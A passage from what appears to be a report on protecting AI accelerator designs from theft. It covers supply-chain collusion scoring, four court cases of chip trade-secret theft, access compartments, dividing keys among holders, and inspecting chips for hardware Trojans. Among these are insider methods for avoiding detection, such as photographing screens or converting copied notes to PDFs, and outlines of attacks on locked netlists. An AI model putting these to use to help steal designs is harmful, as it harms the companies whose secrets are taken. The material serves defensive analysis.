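| Complete layout | Split fabrication and camouflaging |
| Locking key | The lock, for anyone with the locked layout |
| Configuration of a reconfigurable block | Redaction, for anyone with the rest of the layout |

A foundry could also simulate a leaked netlist and use it as the oracle for the SAT attack on the locked version before any chip went on sale.

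Kerckhoffs's principle is to put the whole secret into a short key, but a short key is easy to steal. A 128-bit key is 32 hexadecimal characters, which fit on a sticky note. Even the 20-million-bit key for a million-gate universal circuit is only 2.5 megabytes, small enough to email.

### Scoring collusion

*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, NIST, June 2025) offers a framework for ranking groups of dishonest parties. It divides the supply chain into eight stages, and one of its two case studies is about the theft of a locked design.

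| Stage | What happens | What a thief there has |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Customers and planners agree what the chip is for | No design yet |
| Design | Engineers create the circuits | The unlocked design |
| Integration | Engineers combine their own blocks with bought ones | A view of how the locked design divides into modules |
| Manufacturing | Suppliers make and package the chip | The locked design, and experience of many others |
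| Testing | A test firm checks each chip | Some inputs and their correct outputs |
| Provisioning | Someone loads the key and other data | The key |
| Deployment and use | Customers run the chip | A working chip |
| End of life | Owners discard the chip | A working chip |

Thieves at the design and provisioning stages already have the design or the key, so they don't need to attack anything. Rekhi and colleagues conclude that there is no security if the designer is compromised. They rate the other parties from 0 to 10. The analyst gives 10 to a conspiracy of all the relevant parties, then removes one party at a time and judges how much the threat falls.

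The other case study illustrates this with hardware Trojans, which are hidden malicious circuits. A designer, an integrator and a manufacturer working together score 10. The score falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. The designer matters more because someone who knows the circuit can choose a trigger that almost never occurs by accident, while a manufacturer has to fit extra gates into a finished layout, where they are easier to detect.

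For design theft, the integrator, manufacturer, tester and user together receive the score of 10. A manufacturer is a strong attacker even alone, because it can compare the locked netlist with other designs it has handled. If it also has a working chip, it can run the SAT attack. An integrator could then help divide the problem into smaller pieces.

These scores are judgements, and Rekhi and colleagues took no measurements to support them. They show only the order of the groups, so a threat that scores 8 isn't necessarily twice as severe as one that scores 4. Rekhi and colleagues describe this as deliberate, since one analyst may care most about how long an attack takes and another about its chance of success.

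The scale also leaves out how hard a conspiracy is to keep secret. If each of four conspirators had an independent 10% chance of exposing the plot, the chance of exposure would be

1 − 0.9^4 ≈ 34%

However, if an accelerator is on open sale, a foundry can buy a working one without an accomplice. For such chips, the starting assumption should be that the manufacturer also has a user's access, rather than treating this as a worst case.

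The next table shows the smallest group that could assemble a complete design under each measure described in earlier sections, assuming the measure works as intended until the chip goes on sale.

| Measure | Before the chip goes on sale | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | The foundry | The foundry |
| Logic locking | The foundry and whoever loads the key | The foundry, by attacking a chip it buys |
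| Split fabrication | Both foundries | The first foundry, by imaging the upper wiring |
| Key wired into the package | The foundry and the packager | The foundry, by opening the package |
| Dies from different makers | The makers of every important die and of the wiring between them | The main die's maker, by reverse engineering the rest |

One employee of the designer with access to the full netlist could replace any of these groups.

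### Four theft cases

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). Some described the tensor processing unit (TPU), the chip that Google designs to train its own AI models, including its instruction sets, its internal specifications and how its main components work. Other files covered Google's networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. None of the indictment's seven categories of trade secrets mentions RTL, netlists or layouts.

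Ding copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Google first detected uploads in December 2023, when he uploaded more files from China to a second account. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Three weeks later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of a start-up. It then searched its network records and found the earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before.

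In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Prosecutors said 105 of the documents were trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, as The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reported. The theft convictions stood, and Ding received a prison sentence one day short of a year (NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

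Locking or splitting the TPU would not have helped, because Ding took written explanations of how the system works, and his job allowed him to read confidential material about it. The court called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If so, a more careful thief might have avoided detection.

Another case concerns Google's Tensor, a processor for Pixel phones that is distinct from the TPU. In February 2026, US prosecutors charged three engineers, two of whom had worked at Google, with conspiracy, theft of trade secrets and obstruction. One of the two allegedly sent more than 300 files to an outside communications service, and the other allegedly sent 34, according to Jacobs in *Former Google engineers charged with stealing Tensor chip trade secrets*. The trade secrets included material on processor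 security and cryptography. The charges remain unproven, and no verdict appears to be public.

Google's security systems detected the transfers in August 2023, and the company revoked the engineer's access. The US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* alleges that she and her husband, who worked at another technology company, then spent months photographing hundreds of screens of confidential information from both companies, a method that leaves no record on the employer's network.

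Larger files are harder to copy by photographing a screen. If a screen shows 60 lines and a netlist has one gate per line, photographing the 42 billion gates in one of Rubin's compute dies would take 700 million pictures. A module with 60,000 lines of RTL would take 1,000 pictures, which someone could feasibly take over a few months. A specification might take a few dozen, and a locking key only one. Locking the layout would not protect the RTL or the specification.

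In Taiwan, thieves have targeted TSMC's own secrets. Chen Li-ming left TSMC for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese supplier of manufacturing equipment to TSMC, then asked former colleagues for information about TSMC's 2-nanometre process. In August 2023 one of them met him in a meeting room at TSMC's headquarters and opened a file on a work laptop, according to the court's summary as reported by Domino Theory. Chen photographed trade secrets about etching equipment from the file to help his new employer win orders.

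TSMC noticed unusual activity, investigated and reported the case to the authorities on 8 July 2025 (Hsieh, Chang and Wu, *3 TSMC employees indicted on trade secret theft charges*, 2025). That was almost two years after the meeting. In April 2026 a court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison and three other TSMC engineers to between two and six years. It also fined Tokyo Electron's subsidiary NT$150 million (about US$4.7 million). Investigators had found TSMC secrets still in the subsidiary's cloud storage (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case*, 2026). In July the Supreme Court rejected appeals by two of the former employees, making their sentences final (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*, 2026).

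Also in July, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted a former TSMC deputy manager for allegedly copying 21 documents and taking them home. They say he planned to use the documents to impress investors in a semiconductor analysis company in China, and have asked for a seven-year sentence. *Ex-TSMC manager indicted over alleged bid to leak secrets to China* (Hsieh and Kao, 2026) reports that TSMC found irregularities through an internal investigation and recovered all the copies before any technology was passed on. The criminal case arose from a separate investigation into an alleged Chinese spy network. The documents covered manufacturing processes and materials, according to Liu's *Ex-TSMC worker indicted for alleged trade secret theft*.

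A lock on a customer's chip can't protect a foundry's process recipe. Split fabrication might put the recipe at greater risk, because two foundries would have to share some process details to make their layers fit together.

Internal monitoring helped detect all four cases, but they are weak evidence of how often monitoring works, because thefts that nobody notices don't reach court and companies may keep some of the others quiet. None of the four is publicly known to have involved a complete netlist, a layout or a locking key, though undetected or undisclosed thefts may have. Companies may also guard those files better, or thieves may prefer documents that are easier to carry and understand.

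### Limiting what one employee can take

The simplest protection against insiders is to give fewer people access. The two sides in Ding's case disagreed about how widely Google had shared the files he took.

The indictment of Ding says Google restricted the trade secrets to employees whose work related to them. But his lawyers said more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied, Bloomberg Government reported.

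If one in every 10,000 people who can read a file leaked it each year, the company could expect 16 leaks a year with 160,000 readers, but only one every 20 years with 500.

A chip designer can reduce access further by dividing the RTL into compartments. If a chip has 40 blocks and each engineer can read two, at least 20 engineers would have to collude to collect them all. But the blocks aren't equally valuable. In a chip like Rubin, which repeats one core 224 times, the few people who can read that core's blocks have access to much of what a thief would want.

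Some work, such as full-chip simulation and final timing checks, requires the whole design. The chip company can run these jobs on a guarded server that returns results without letting engineers download the design files. The server's administrators remain a risk because they may have more access than any engineer.

Small compartments also make access logs more useful. Google recorded file transfers and compared the locations of employees' logins with their door badges, but it did not examine its records of Ding's uploads for months. False alarms are one difficulty in reviewing such logs. If a system wrongly flags 0.1% of people each day, it produces 160 false alarms a day among 160,000 people, but only one every two days among 500, few enough for investigators to look into properly.

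Requiring several approvals protects files when they have to leave the company, such as when the layout goes to the foundry. The release system can block a file until three people have signed its digital fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file. This stops one employee from sending the layout elsewhere through the official system or swapping in a modified version after approval, but it doesn't stop anyone from photographing the layout.

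### Dividing a key among five people

A designer can also divide a key so that no single employee holds it. The licensing example in an earlier section used a straight line, which any two points determine. A curve with an x² term takes three points, so a designer can give five people one point each, and any three of them can rebuild the key.

Suppose the key is 9, and every result is the remainder after division by 17. The designer picks two random numbers, here 4 and 2, and calculates

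y = 9 + 4x + 2x²

for each holder.

| Holder (x) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y before division | 15 | 25 | 39 | 57 | 79 |
| Share (remainder) | 15 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 11 |

Holders 1, 2 and 3 can recover the key by calculating

3 × 15 − 3 × 8 + 5 = 26

which leaves a remainder of 9. Holders 2, 3 and 4 use different multipliers:

6 × 8 − 8 × 5 + 3 × 6 = 26

Together, holders 1 and 2 know only that the key is 21 plus the third holder's share, modulo 17. That share could be any number from 0 to 16, so the key could be too, and their two shares do not help them narrow it down. A real 128-bit key works the same way with a much larger number in place of 17.

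If each holder has an independent 5% chance of being dishonest, there is about a 0.12% chance that at least three of the five are dishonest. The holders aren't independent if they all report to the same manager or store their shares on the same company's servers.

Dividing a key suits keys that people rarely use, such as one that unlocks an encrypted archive of finished designs or authorises the activation of new chips. It gives less protection to the locking key, because every working chip still holds the whole key. It also does not protect the unlocked RTL that engineers read every day.

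### Inspecting a design that nobody may see whole

Compartments make theft harder, but they can also make sabotage easier to hide. An engineer who reviews only one block may not recognise half of a Trojan if the other half is in a colleague's block. Inspectors outside the company face a similar problem.

A Trojan with a rare trigger is unlikely to activate during ordinary tests. Inspectors can instead take apart a sample chip, image its layers and compare them with a trusted copy of the layout. The designer has to give them that copy, which could then leak from the inspectors too.

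The designer could show inspectors only a random sample of the layout. Suppose it divides a die into 10,000 tiles, each with about 4.2 million gates, and a Trojan changes one tile. Checking 100 tiles gives a 1% chance of finding it. A 95% chance requires checking 9,500 tiles, which reveals almost the whole layout. Sampling works much better against widespread changes. If a foundry altered 300 tiles, checking 100 would find at least one of them about 95% of the time.

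Inspectors could also divide the work. For a split chip, one team could compare the lower layers with the first foundry's files while another compared the upper layers with the second's, so neither team would need the complete layout. A locked chip is easy to compare with its locked layout because the inspectors don't need the key. Camouflaged chips are harder to inspect because inspectors may be unable to tell whether the foundry built the right version of a disguised gate.

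These comparisons show only that the chip matches the files. They can't reveal a Trojan that the designer put in the files, or confirm that a promised usage meter works. Checking for either requires understanding how the parts behave together, which may not be possible for a locked design without its key.

Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) propose neutral third-party verifiers and ways to share data while preserving privacy in the Oxford paper *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*. They find no existing countermeasure sufficient alone and recommend combining several, with the strictest checks for the chips whose compromise would do the most harm. They hope such checks could support agreements on AI even between rival countries.

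A neutral verifier would help a buyer who doesn't trust the designer or the foundry. But a verifier with complete layouts from several companies would be an attractive target for thieves, and would be a single party with a complete copy. Dividing control of the verifier's encrypted archive would reduce these risks. For example, five countries could each hold a share of the key, with at least three needed to open a design. The computer doing the comparison would still need the unencrypted files while it worked.

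That computer could limit what its operators learn by reporting only whether each tile matches. For 10,000 tiles, that is at most 10,000 bits, enough to describe roughly 230 gates at the earlier estimate of 44 bits per gate for a million-gate circuit. But real chips never match their files exactly, because the foundry corrects shapes and adds filler metal. If the software can't tell these differences from tampering, a person has to look at the tile and its layout.
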